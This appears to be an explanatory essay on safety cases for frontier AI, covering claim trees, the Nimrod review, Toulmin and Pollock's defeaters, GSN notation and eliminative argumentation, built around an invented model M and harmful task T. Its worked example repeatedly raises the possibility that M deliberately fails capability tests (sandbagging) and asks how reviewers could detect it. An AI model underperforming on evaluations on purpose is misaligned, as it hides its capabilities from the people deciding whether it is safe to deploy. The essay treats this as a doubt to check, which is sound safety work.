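# Defeaters and eliminative argumentation as tools for challenging safety claims

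## Safety cases and the difficulty of finding their weak steps

A safety case is a document that lays out, step by step, the argument and evidence for thinking a system safe enough to use in a stated setting. The term "assurance case" is broader and also covers arguments for other properties, such as security. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and many other industries followed. A safety case can contain errors that are hard to see. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a specific part of the argument. Two methods, eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0, require the people who write or review a safety case to look for defeaters and answer them.

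*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments, evidence, and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). In its example for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models), the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator then decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. The developer must therefore explain why its test results are enough, since the results alone are not a safety case.

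Frontier developers have adopted safety cases to differing degrees. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind has also written a safety case arguing that its models are unable to scheme. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

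### How to read a claim tree

Authors often draw a safety case as a claim tree, in which a top claim rests on smaller claims and these rest on evidence. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, a circle cites an item of evidence, and a parallelogram, called a strategy, describes how the claims beneath it support the claim above. Other shapes hold assumptions, justifications and context. Solid arrowheads mark support, and hollow arrowheads mark context.

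CAE looks much like GSN apart from its shapes and the direction of its arrows. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) sees a larger difference in emphasis, in that CAE authors may justify each step at length, whereas GSN authors rely more on the diagram's structure to convey the argument.

To read a tree, a reader starts at the top and asks whether the items directly beneath each claim would, if all true, be enough to establish it. The tree's author has asserted that they would, but may be wrong. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for GSN, states that drawing an argument in the notation does not establish its truth. Most steps are also inductive, so true premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it.

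An invented example will serve from here on. A developer wants its engineers to use a new model, M, inside the company. M would be dangerous if it could perform some harmful task, T. The developer would rather not let M attempt T itself, so it runs ten proxy tests, which are tasks that stand in for T, and M fails them all. The claim tree looks like this:

- Top claim: M is safe for the developer's engineers to use.
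  - Inability claim: M cannot perform T.
    - Results claim: M failed all ten proxy tests. (Evidence: the test report.)
    - Proxy claim: the ten tests reflect what T requires.

This is a small version of an argument that a system is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. The tree is quick to read and looks complete, but it has two gaps. The step up to the top claim works only if T is the one harm that matters when engineers use M, and no box in the diagram contains that claim. The proxy claim also has no support beneath it. GSN lets the author leave it unsupported by putting a hollow diamond under it to mark it as undeveloped, or by redrawing it as an assumption, but a hurried reader may overlook either.

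Published arguments have similar gaps. Feakins and colleagues point to a CAE tree about cyberattacks in which the claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel attacks rested directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence was enough.

### The Nimrod review and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe low in the fuselage. Fuel and hot pipes had been close together in the Nimrod for decades, and the aircraft's safety case, finished in March 2005, should have identified this fire hazard.

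The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* (2009), the safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, and it "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review also said that drawing up the case had become a "tick-box" exercise (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

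In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a talk to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases tended to argue that a platform was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. He similarly warned that because the ultimate goal in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is to prove that the system is safe, authors must take care that the logic determines the answer and not the other way round.

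The usual name for this failing is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. Reviewers have it too, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson pointed out in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). She argued that without some way of combating the bias, safety cases would work less well than prescriptive rules based on historical precedent. Researchers more sympathetic to safety cases do not dismiss the worry. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), count confirmation bias among the credible objections, and Hobbs, in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of it.

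Nimrod is weaker evidence for any particular remedy than its frequent appearance in this debate might suggest, because much else went wrong. The ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, the crews and engineers who operated the fleet had no part in it, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave also reported that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. If so, anyone who checked the list of risks against the claim that the aircraft was safe could have seen part of the problem. A better method of criticism would have helped only if somebody had used it, and ordinary diligence might have worked as well.

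### How reviewers examine an ordinary tree

Conventional review already includes much criticism. The SCSC guidance adopts a staged procedure that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, presented in 2007. The stages run from easy to hard, and a reviewer who gets stuck at one may do best to stop and send the case back.

Kelly's first step is comprehension, in which the reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence. This can be hard when the case is badly written. The reviewer then checks whether the argument is well formed, looking for circular reasoning, claims with no support and evidence with no evident role. Software can do some of this work. In the Model M tree, these checks would immediately find the unsupported proxy claim. Next, the reviewer asks whether the author has expressed the argument fully enough to judge. For the proxy claim, the reviewer would ask what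 "reflect" means, which version of M was tested and what tools it had.

After that comes the stage that Kelly calls argument criticism and defeat, where the reviewer asks whether the premises are strong enough to carry the conclusion. SCSC lists six things to consider, and most of them bite on Model M:

- Coverage: do the ten tests touch every skill that T needs?
- Dependency: do the tests share a design flaw, so that ten failures amount to little more than one?
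- Definition: has the developer drawn the setting so narrowly that the claim no longer describes how engineers will use M?
- Directness: how far do the tests bear on T itself, given that M never attempted it?
- Relevance: did the developer test the model it intends to deploy, or an earlier version?
- Robustness: did M fail by a wide margin, or nearly pass?

The reviewer also audits the evidence by checking that the test report exists and records ten failures. SCSC gives the example of a claim that the hazard log shows every hazard closed out, which the reviewer tests by opening the log, a check that would have been worth making on the Nimrod.

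Under the guidance, reviewers should also consider facts the author has left out and look for circumstances in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. SCSC ranks this search for counter-evidence among the hardest parts of the work, because it has no natural end and because only someone who knows the field well can tell that something is missing. Organisations that review their own cases should include people with some independence from the authors, or people who can imagine being the official who has to approve the system. GSN has an optional extension for drawing challenges into the tree.

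Defeaters should therefore be compared with what a competent reviewer can do with a claim tree, Kelly's stages and a list of comments at the end. A reviewer using defeaters has the same tree and expertise, but must also record each doubt against the part of the argument it attacks and track whether anyone has answered it. This extra work is justified only if it improves the review enough. Comparing it with the work of someone who merely reads the tree and signs would overstate the benefit of defeaters.

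### What it means to locate a weak step

A weak step is a claim, inference or item of evidence that does not give the support the argument needs from it. To locate one, a reviewer has to identify the node, what is wrong with it, and how the problem affects the top claim. SCSC already asks for some of this by advising reviewers to be as specific as possible, since the comment "lack of coverage" is more useful to an author than "insufficient argument".

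Suppose a reviewer of the Model M case writes that the evaluation is unconvincing. That may be right, but it is of little use to the developer and even less to a board deciding whether to let engineers use M. A more useful objection would be that the proxy claim fails because the tests ran M without the software tools that engineers will give it, and M might manage T with those tools. The results claim still holds, since M did fail ten tests. The inability claim loses its support, though it may still be true. Because the top claim rests on the inability claim alone, the case as written no longer justifies letting engineers use M. The reviewer has not shown that M is dangerous, but does not need to, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

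Other flaws affect less of the argument. If the log for one of the ten tests is corrupt, the flaw is in the evidence for the results claim, and its effect depends on which test is missing. If the other nine cover the same skills, the conclusion hardly changes, but if the lost test was the only one of some skill that T requires, the flaw may undermine the top-level claim. Working out this effect is the hardest part of the job, and a reviewer who only reports the corrupt log leaves it to someone else.

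### The case for defeaters

The argument for using defeaters on frontier AI safety cases has four premises, any of which could fail while the others held.

One premise is that looking for doubts finds more real flaws than ordinary review does. This premise responds most directly to confirmation bias, because explaining how M might be able to perform T is a different task from judging whether the case is persuasive. The flaws have to be real because, as SCSC points out, it is always possible in theory to find some circumstance that would break an inductive step, so a determined reviewer can generate doubts indefinitely. A method that doubled the number of recorded doubts without finding any more real flaws would only use up the developer's time.

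Attaching doubts to nodes must also show where the flaws lie. This works well for the untested tools, since the doubt clearly belongs to the proxy claim. Omissions are harder to locate. If M could do some other serious harm that nobody thought to list, no claim in the tree mentions it, and the reviewer has to recognise that the doubt belongs to the step between the inability claim and the top claim.

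Tracing doubts upward also has to show which claims they affect. That requires a tree that accurately shows which claims depend on which, and a way to judge how much a weakened premise weakens the conclusion. On the second point, Rushby found no satisfactory or generally agreed way of assessing inductive arguments. Tracing is easy in the Model M tree because the whole case depends on one line of argument. When several partly independent lines support the top claim, two careful reviewers could agree about a flaw and still disagree about its consequences.

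Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in industries where they are routine, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, whereas the frontier AI literature tends to present a model as safe because its developer could not find problems with it at deployment. A reviewer of a case built this way has few design decisions to question. Most of the useful doubts will be about the tests, and whether a capable model would have shown its abilities in them, which even specialists may be unable to settle.

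## What a defeater is and which part of an argument it attacks

To say which part of an argument a doubt attacks, a reviewer has to know what the parts are. Toulmin argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that the traditional division into premises and a conclusion is too simple, because someone who challenges a claim may be asking either of two questions. A challenger who asks "What have you got to go on?" wants facts, which Toulmin called data. One who asks "How do you get there?" wants a warrant, the general rule that permits the step from those facts to the claim.

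In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry is presumably a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born there generally are British subjects, but Harry might be an exception if both his parents were foreigners or if he has become an American citizen. Toulmin called such exceptions rebuttals and gave them their own place in his diagram, apart from the data and the warrant.

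Toulmin left it unclear how much a rebuttal proves. Bex and Prakken point out in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic* that he usually describes a rebuttal as stopping the rule from applying, but that in several of his examples it also seems to establish the opposite conclusion. The Bermuda exceptions plausibly differ in this way. If Harry has become an American, he is probably no longer British. If his parents were foreigners, the Bermuda rule may not cover him, but he could still be British for another reason.

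The American philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction explicitly, though he seems to have reached it independently of Toulmin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces his theory to Roderick Chisholm, who argued that how things look gives us good reasons for beliefs about them, but that further facts can defeat those reasons. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, finds no sign that Toulmin influenced Pollock directly.

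Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, starts from a reason P that supports a conclusion Q without guaranteeing it. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between P and Q, because it is a reason for denying that P would be true only if Q were true. In his example, an object looks red, which is normally a good reason to think it is red. Suppose you then learn that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. This is an undercutting defeater, because you can no longer tell the object's colour from how it looks. You have no new reason to think it is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light. If you carried the object outside and saw that it was white, you would have a rebutting defeater.

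Pollock held that these two kinds were enough, but safety engineers use a third, for doubts about the evidence. This is partly because an earlier definition of Pollock's, quoted by Verheij, requires a defeater to be logically consistent with the premise P. Discovering that P is false therefore does not defeat the step from P to Q, and is instead an objection to whatever reasoning led to P. That works if the argument includes all the reasoning behind its premises. The reasoning in a safety case, however, ends at test reports and logs that come from outside the argument, so a reviewer needs a separate category for doubts about them. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* gives the general scheme, in which one can attack an argument's premises, its inferences or its conclusion.

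Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, credit Tim Kelly's staged review procedure with first applying defeaters of this sort to assurance cases. Kelly used only rebuttal and undercutting. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute illustrate all three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a juvenile of a species that flies, that undercuts the inference. If Tweety is really a bat, that undermines the premise. Bats can fly, so the conclusion would still be true, but the argument would give no reason to believe it.

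### The three kinds in the Model M case

In a claim tree, most premises are themselves claims, and a reason to think one of them false is a rebutting defeater of that claim. That leaves the word "undermining" for doubts about the evidence at the bottom. Goodenough and colleagues begin rebutting and undercutting defeaters with "unless" and undermining ones with "but". In that style, the Model M case might attract these three:

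- Against the inability claim (rebutting): unless M performed T last week, when an engineer gave it a code interpreter.
- Against the step from the results and proxy claims to the inability claim (undercutting): unless M failed the tests on purpose.
- Against the test report (undermining): but the testing software crashed during three of the ten runs and logged each crash as a failure.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. If the engineer's account is right, the inability claim is false no matter how many more tests M fails. The developer can change M or narrow the claim to say that M cannot perform T without a code interpreter. The narrower claim supports only permission to use M without one. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists two other responses to evidence against a claim: showing that the evidence is mistaken, or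 accepting it and having less confidence in the claim.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that an argument's premises could be true and its conclusion still false. M failed all ten tests, and the tests reflect what T requires, but M could have failed them deliberately and still be able to perform T. Ten more tests of the same sort would not help, because M could deliberately fail those too. To repair the inference, the developer needs to add the premise that M was performing as well as it could. The developer might support that premise by training M on similar tasks and checking whether its scores suddenly jump.

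An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. M may well have failed all ten tests, but the report does not show this because it counts crashes as failures. The developer needs new evidence, which it can get by fixing the software and repeating the three runs that crashed. If M fails them, the rest of the argument can stay as it was.

These pairings of defeater and repair are only rules of thumb. The better inference about M's effort needs new evidence, and a developer could answer any of the three defeaters by making a weaker claim. In the safety case for a medical infusion pump, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński answered some defeaters by changing the main argument, some by adding an argument for confidence in it, and some by doing both. The distinction still matters because developers can always run more tests, and more tests are often the wrong answer to an undercutting defeater.

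### Hazards, assumptions, counterexamples and residual doubts

People who work on safety already have several words for things that might go wrong, and it is easy to confuse them with defeaters.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whereas a defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. On the Nimrod, fuel close to a very hot pipe was a hazard, and the safety case's failure to deal with it was a defeater for the claim that the aircraft was safe. Goodenough notes that the presence of a hazard would contradict a claim of safety, so a hazard can be the basis of a rebutting defeater. But many defeaters involve no hazard. For example, three crashed test runs weaken the case without harming anyone.

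Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, define an assumption as a claim that the author asserts as true without justifying it. A defeater gives a reason not to rely on that claim. If the Model M case assumes that engineers will not connect M to the internet, the news that two teams have already done so is a defeater.

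Counterexamples are more closely related to defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues define a rebutting defeater as a counterexample to a claim, but Pollock's definition includes any reason for denying the claim. For example, if another model trained by the same developer on the same data as M can perform T, that is some reason to doubt the claim that M cannot, though it is not a counterexample. Anyone can imagine a counterexample to an inference, but it is only worth recording as a defeater if the reviewer has a reason to think the real world might be like that.

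A residual doubt is an unresolved defeater that the people responsible have explicitly accepted, with reasons. The term describes the defeater's status, whichever node it attacks. Goodenough and colleagues use it more loosely, for any defeater not yet eliminated, but that usage doesn't distinguish a risk that somebody has knowingly accepted from one that nobody has dealt with yet.

### Doubts that are hard to place

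Some doubts apply to several nodes. Suppose the developer expands the Model M case to cover two more harmful tasks, U and V, each with its own tests. The worry that M fails tests on purpose now applies to three steps. If the reviewer records it only against T, a reader may conclude that the arguments about U and V are sound. If the reviewer records three unconnected defeaters, one problem looks like three, and different engineers may answer them inconsistently. It seems best to record three defeaters and link them by their shared reason. They need separate entries because the developer may be able to answer one and not the others. For example, further training might reveal what M can really do on T, while no suitable training tasks exist for U.

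A vague unease, such as "I don't trust these evaluations", is not yet a defeater, because the reviewer has not identified a node or given a reason. But experienced reviewers often sense a problem before they can describe it, and a process that accepted only finished defeaters would lose those hunches. Attaching the unease to the top claim would only make it look precise. The reviewer would do better to keep it in a list of comments, then go through the tree asking which claim they would refuse to sign. Bloomfield and colleagues include some very general sources of doubt, such as the possibility that personal bias has affected the case. Such a worry can prompt a search, but the developer cannot answer it until somebody says what the bias affected.

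### Whether a defeater is just a claim in disguise

A sceptic might object that recording a doubt doesn't require a new kind of node. For example, the previous section raised the doubt that the developer tested M without the software tools engineers will give it. The author could add a claim to the tree, "the tests gave M every tool that engineers will give it", and look for evidence. If there is none, any careful reader can see that the claim is unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say that one can address rebutting defeaters with negated sub-claims.

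The objection has good formal support. Bex and Prakken translated Toulmin's scheme into a standard system of formal argumentation by turning each rebuttal into an assumption that the exception does not apply. They proved that one argument attacks another exactly when its translation attacks the other's translation, so every argument has the same status, accepted or not, in both systems. A reviewer can therefore use an ordinary premise to defeat any argument that a separate exception would defeat.

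The translation turns an exception that undercut a step into an attack on one of the premises. The Model M tree has an example, because its author wrote down the proxy claim. The missing tools are a reason to think that claim false, so they rebut it. If the author had left the proxy claim out and argued directly from ten failures to inability, the same doubt would undercut the step. Whether a doubt rebuts or undercuts, and which part of the argument it attacks, both depend on how much of the reasoning the author wrote down.

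One argument for a separate node comes from Toulmin's example of Harry. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, whereas the fact that his parents were not foreigners only removes an exception. Nobody would infer from the second fact alone that he was British. If a tree shows both facts as identical boxes, readers have to work out for themselves which one supports the claim and which one rules out an exception.

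Rewording can also shift the burden of proof. Verheij describes a formal version of a legal rule that people have legal capacity unless someone can show that they are minors. Under weak negation, the rule applies if nobody can show that a person is a minor, whereas ordinary negation requires somebody to show that the person is not one. The translation by Bex and Prakken uses weak negation, so each assumption stands until someone produces an argument against it. That is too lenient for a safety case, where the developer carries the burden of proof. Once a reviewer has raised a credible doubt about the tools, the developer should have to answer it even if the reviewer cannot prove that tools would make a difference. An open defeater shows that the developer still has to answer the doubt, which marking the claim as an assumption may hide.

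On the sceptic's own terms, I think the best reply is about what people can honestly write down before the question is settled.

 

While nobody knows whether the tools matter, stating that the tests gave M every tool would add an unestablished claim to the case, whereas a defeater accurately records that someone doubts it. That record stays useful after the developer has answered the doubt. Goodenough and colleagues observed that the structure of an ordinary GSN argument about a medical device's keypad did not show which doubts the claims and evidence were meant to remove. Someone who revises the Model M case next year may delete the claim about tools as clutter if they cannot see why it is there.

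These benefits are all practical, and software that attaches review comments to boxes and tracks each comment until someone closes it would provide most of them. The sceptic is right that a defeater adds nothing to the logic of the argument.

### How GSN and the metamodel record a challenge

The third version of the GSN standard added a notation for challenges, called the dialectic extension. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links it to Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases. A dashed line with an open arrowhead marks a challenge and runs from a claim or item of evidence to any element of the diagram or any arrow between elements. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross over whatever it has defeated. A challenge can also target another challenge, so the same diagram can show a doubt and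 the developer's answer to it.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) states that the extension names only rebuttal and undercutting defeaters. In practice, the target of the dashed line shows much of what a label would. A challenge to a claim is usually rebutting, a challenge to an arrow between claims is usually undercutting, and a challenge to an item of evidence is usually undermining.

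The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, published by the Object Management Group, a software standards body, specifies what data an assurance-case tool should store, whichever notation the tool displays. It represents counter-arguments and counter-evidence by setting a marker called isCounter on the link between two items. Under proposed text for version 2.4, when such a link connects two claims and the first is undefeated, the second is defeated. The proposal also gives each item a status of defeated, not defeated or not yet determined, and a field recording whether an assessor's opinion, the logic of the argument or a stated rule decided that status. That field would let a board distinguish a claim defeated by one assessor's opinion from a claim that fails because something supporting it has failed.

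### How precisely a node locates a flaw

Attaching a doubt to a node forces the reviewer to be specific, but two careful reviewers may still choose different nodes. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński had this problem with their infusion pump safety argument, which had more than 600 elements. The review produced 127 defeaters, and the reviewer often found it difficult to assign each one to one of five types. A scenario in which a claim failed looked like evidence against the claim, but on closer analysis the fault could be an inference rule that did not fit the context. The argument was an unfinished research draft, so the number of defeaters means little, but the difficulty would arise in a finished case too.

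The difficulty is greatest for rebutting defeaters. If M has performed T, the inability claim is false, and there must also be a fault beneath it, in the report, the results claim, the proxy claim or the step that joins them. The engineer's discovery does not show which, so the reviewer still has to find out. Undercutting and undermining defeaters are more informative here because they identify a faulty step or piece of evidence.

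Some flaws in an argument are not in any single claim. Suppose the developer argues separately that M cannot perform each of a hundred harmful tasks, and is rightly 99% confident about each one. If the errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that M can perform at least one of the tasks, even though no individual claim warrants a defeater. Pollock discusses a similar puzzle about a lottery with a million tickets, in which it seems reasonable to conclude that any given ticket will lose, although one must win.

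The doubt here is about the step that combines the hundred claims. GSN allows a reviewer to challenge an arrow, but this step has a hundred arrows, which the standard treats as one indivisible link. Challenging one arrow would seem to be an objection to a single task. Challenging the strategy box above the claims would be clearer, if the author has drawn one.

The proposed metamodel would let an assessor record an omission as a "gap", a statement that something is absent from the case, and link it to replacement elements. Other flaws lie in the relation between distant parts of a tree. For example, "use" might mean supervised use in the claim about testing and unsupervised use in the top claim. Each claim may be true as its author meant it, so a reviewer who checks one node at a time could approve every node and miss the change of meaning.

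## How eliminative argumentation builds confidence by ruling out doubts

Defeaters can be used to support a claim as well as to challenge it. If a developer lists the ways a claim could be false and shows that none of them holds, that is an argument for the claim. Philosophers call this eliminative induction. Eliminative argumentation is a notation and method for applying it to safety cases.

### Bacon, Cohen and the bees

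In the more familiar kind of induction, each new case that fits a generalisation makes it a little more credible. Francis Bacon objected in 1620 that people who simply list favourable cases draw conclusions from too few facts. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), a NASA study, describes his alternative. A scientist studying heat would list hot things, such as the sun's rays, in one table, closely similar things that are not hot in a second, and things whose heat varies in a third. The scientist would then reject any explanation of heat that was missing from a case in the first table, present in a case in the second, or did not vary with the heat in the third. Bacon hoped to establish degrees of certainty in this way but never explained how to measure them.

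In the 1970s, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed a measure of how strongly tests support a generalisation. One of his examples was Karl von Frisch's study of whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue card and watched whether bees came back to it. However often they returned, they might have been finding the sugar by its smell or shape, so he varied those too. Cohen thought every field has a list of such relevant variables, each of which can falsify at least one generalisation in the field. The investigator puts the variables most likely to falsify a generalisation first. The second test varies the first two variables, the third varies the first three, and so on. If a generalisation passes the first i of n tests, Cohen grades its support as i|n, read "i out of n".

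Repeating a test can lower this grade by exposing a mistake in an earlier result, but it can never raise it. Similarly, if the developer ran the ten proxy tests on Model M a hundred more times under the same conditions, it could be surer that the failures were not flukes, but it would still know nothing about how M performs with a code interpreter.

### The notation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, applied Cohen's idea to safety cases, replacing his relevant variables with defeaters. They first kept the ordinary claim tree and added a second one, in which each claim stated that some defeater was false. In 2013 they put everything into one diagram, called a confidence map, and in 2015 they named the whole method eliminative argumentation.

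*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists five components of an eliminative argument: claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and terminators. Claims and evidence are similar to those in a claim tree. An inference rule spells out a step that a claim tree shows only as an arrow. In a confidence map about a medical device, Goodenough and colleagues wrote one such rule as "If results of a review reveal no ambiguities, keypad markings are unambiguous." Because the rule has its own box, a reviewer can attach an undercutting defeater to it, such as the possibility that the review was deficient.

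Terminators mark where a branch ends. The 2015 version had two, as Graydon explains. "OK" on an inference rule means that the rule is a tautology, so its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. "Assumed OK" means that the author sees no point in raising another doubt. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023), Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues also put "OK" on evidence that they accepted without further question. They marked doubts they were willing to tolerate as "residual" and evidence that did not exist yet as "unavailable".

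More importantly, the original method did not let an author support a claim with smaller claims, as a claim tree does. The author could support a claim only by eliminating reasons to doubt it, so a favourable test result did not count as support until the author had identified the doubt it removed. Diemert and colleagues relaxed this restriction because a complex claim is often easier to argue in parts. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), Assurance 2.0 keeps the positive argument at the centre but can also accommodate eliminative arguments.

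### An eliminative argument for Model M

To build an eliminative argument for the claim that M cannot perform T, the developer first asks what would suggest that the claim is false. One answer is that M passed a proxy test. The test report records ten failures, so the developer cites it and then asks how the report could be wrong. Next, the developer writes down the rule that leads from ten failures to inability, and looks for ways in which M could fail every test and still be able to perform T. The result might look like this:

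- Claim: M cannot perform T.
  - Rebutting defeater: unless M passed at least one proxy test.
    - Evidence: the test report, which records ten failures.
      - Undermining defeater: but the software logged crashes as failures. (Eliminated: the developer repeated the three crashed runs, and M failed them.)
      - Undermining defeater: but the developer tested an earlier version of M. (Eliminated: the version numbers match.)
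  - Inference rule: if M failed all ten proxy tests, M cannot perform T.
    - Undercutting defeater: unless M could perform T without the skills that the tests measure. (Eliminated: specialists found that every known way of performing T needs those skills.)
    - Undercutting defeater: unless M needed more attempts. (Eliminated: M had 100 attempts at each test.)
    - Undercutting defeater: unless M failed on purpose. (Open.)
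    - Undercutting defeater: unless M would pass with the software tools that engineers will give it. (Open.)

The proxy claim had nothing beneath it in the claim tree, but it is now an inference rule with four doubts attached, and a reader can see that two are open.

Goodenough and colleagues summarise such a diagram with a Baconian count, i|n, where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated. They count only the doubts nearest the ends of the branches, so they exclude the rebutting defeater because the two more specific doubts beneath it replace it. That leaves six doubts, of which the developer has eliminated four, so the count is 4|6.

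Suppose a reviewer points out that engineers will be able to fine-tune M, which means training it further on their own data, and that this might give M the skills it lacks. Nobody had listed that doubt, so the count becomes 4|7, even though M is exactly as dangerous as before.

### Why the count is not a probability

Dividing four by seven does not give the probability that M is unable to perform T. Goodenough and colleagues do not allow 2|4 to be simplified to 1|2, because 2|4 leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves only one. A count of 0|7 means only that nobody has eliminated any of the seven doubts, whereas a probability of zero would mean that the claim is false.

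They illustrate the difference with a computer program made of four blocks of code. Each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an egregious error, which causes a failure every time the block runs. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999 to the fourth power, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises the probability only to 0.999, but it raises the count of eliminated doubts from 0|4 to 3|4. The count measures how much checking somebody has done, which may have little to do with how likely the claim was before the checking.

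Authors who want a probability can put it in the claim. In an example from the 2015 version of the method, which Graydon reproduces, the claim is that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, with 99% statistical certainty, and the evidence is 4,603 random tests without a failure. A system that failed once in a thousand uses would have only about a 1% chance of passing that many tests (0.999 to the power of 4,603 is about 0.01). All 4,603 tests together eliminate one doubt, and running another 4,603 would not eliminate any more. Goodenough and colleagues accept this consequence in a similar example, where 30,000 successful tests count for no more than 15,000. This loses information, since a statistician could use the extra tests to support a lower failure rate.

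The author calculates the count for a higher claim by pooling all the doubts beneath it, adding any about the step itself and removing duplicates. Suppose the developer has a count of 5|6 for a similar argument about another harmful task, U, and has eliminated one of two doubts about the step that combines the two tasks. The total is then 10|15. If the worry that M fails on purpose is open for both tasks, and the author treats it as one doubt, the total is 10|14. Both counts are defensible, since the same worry may need a separate answer for each task.

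### Whether the list of doubts is complete

An eliminative argument depends on three premises: that the list of doubts is complete enough, that the developer has eliminated the doubts it claims to have eliminated, and that eliminating them is a reason for more confidence.

If M can perform T even though it failed ten tests, something must explain the failures, and the developer has either listed that explanation or missed it. The probability that M can perform T is therefore no greater than the probability that a listed explanation is true plus the probability that an unlisted one is. Ruling out every listed explanation addresses only the first of these probabilities. A developer that overlooked the most likely explanation could rule out everything on its list and still be wrong to conclude that M cannot perform T.

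Proponents of the method accept that no list of doubts is certain to be complete. Goodenough and colleagues compare it to a hazard analysis, which engineers also expect to extend as they learn more. In their 2013 paper, they acknowledge that most people find it disturbing at first that someone can always think of another doubt. They reply that engineers already decide at some point that they have considered enough, and that a confidence map only makes this decision visible. Diemert and colleagues, two of whom helped to invent the method, concede more in their 2023 paper. They say that listing doubts merely replaces the question of whether the sub-claims are sufficient with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt. The author then also has to argue that the search was good enough, perhaps based on who carried it out and how.

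For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. One difficulty they reported was that the search for defeaters has no clear stopping rule, unlike established techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis.

How much this matters depends on the subject. In the four-block program, the list of places where an error could be is complete unless somebody has overlooked a block. Cohen's method likewise assumes that researchers already know which variables tend to overturn generalisations in their field. People who evaluate AI models know some of these variables, including tools, fine-tuning and deliberate failure, but a new model may have a capability that no earlier model had, and its developer may not have thought to test for it. When the reviewer raises the doubt about fine-tuning,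 the developer should also think it more likely that there is an eighth doubt, which the change from 4|6 to 4|7 does not reflect.

### Whether the developer has really eliminated a doubt

A terminator shows that the author has stopped arguing, not that a doubt is false. In the keypad map, Goodenough and colleagues dismiss the doubt about the design review by claiming that the review followed accepted practice, and they end the branch there because they do not doubt that claim. A reviewer might well doubt it, since a design review can follow accepted practice and still miss something.

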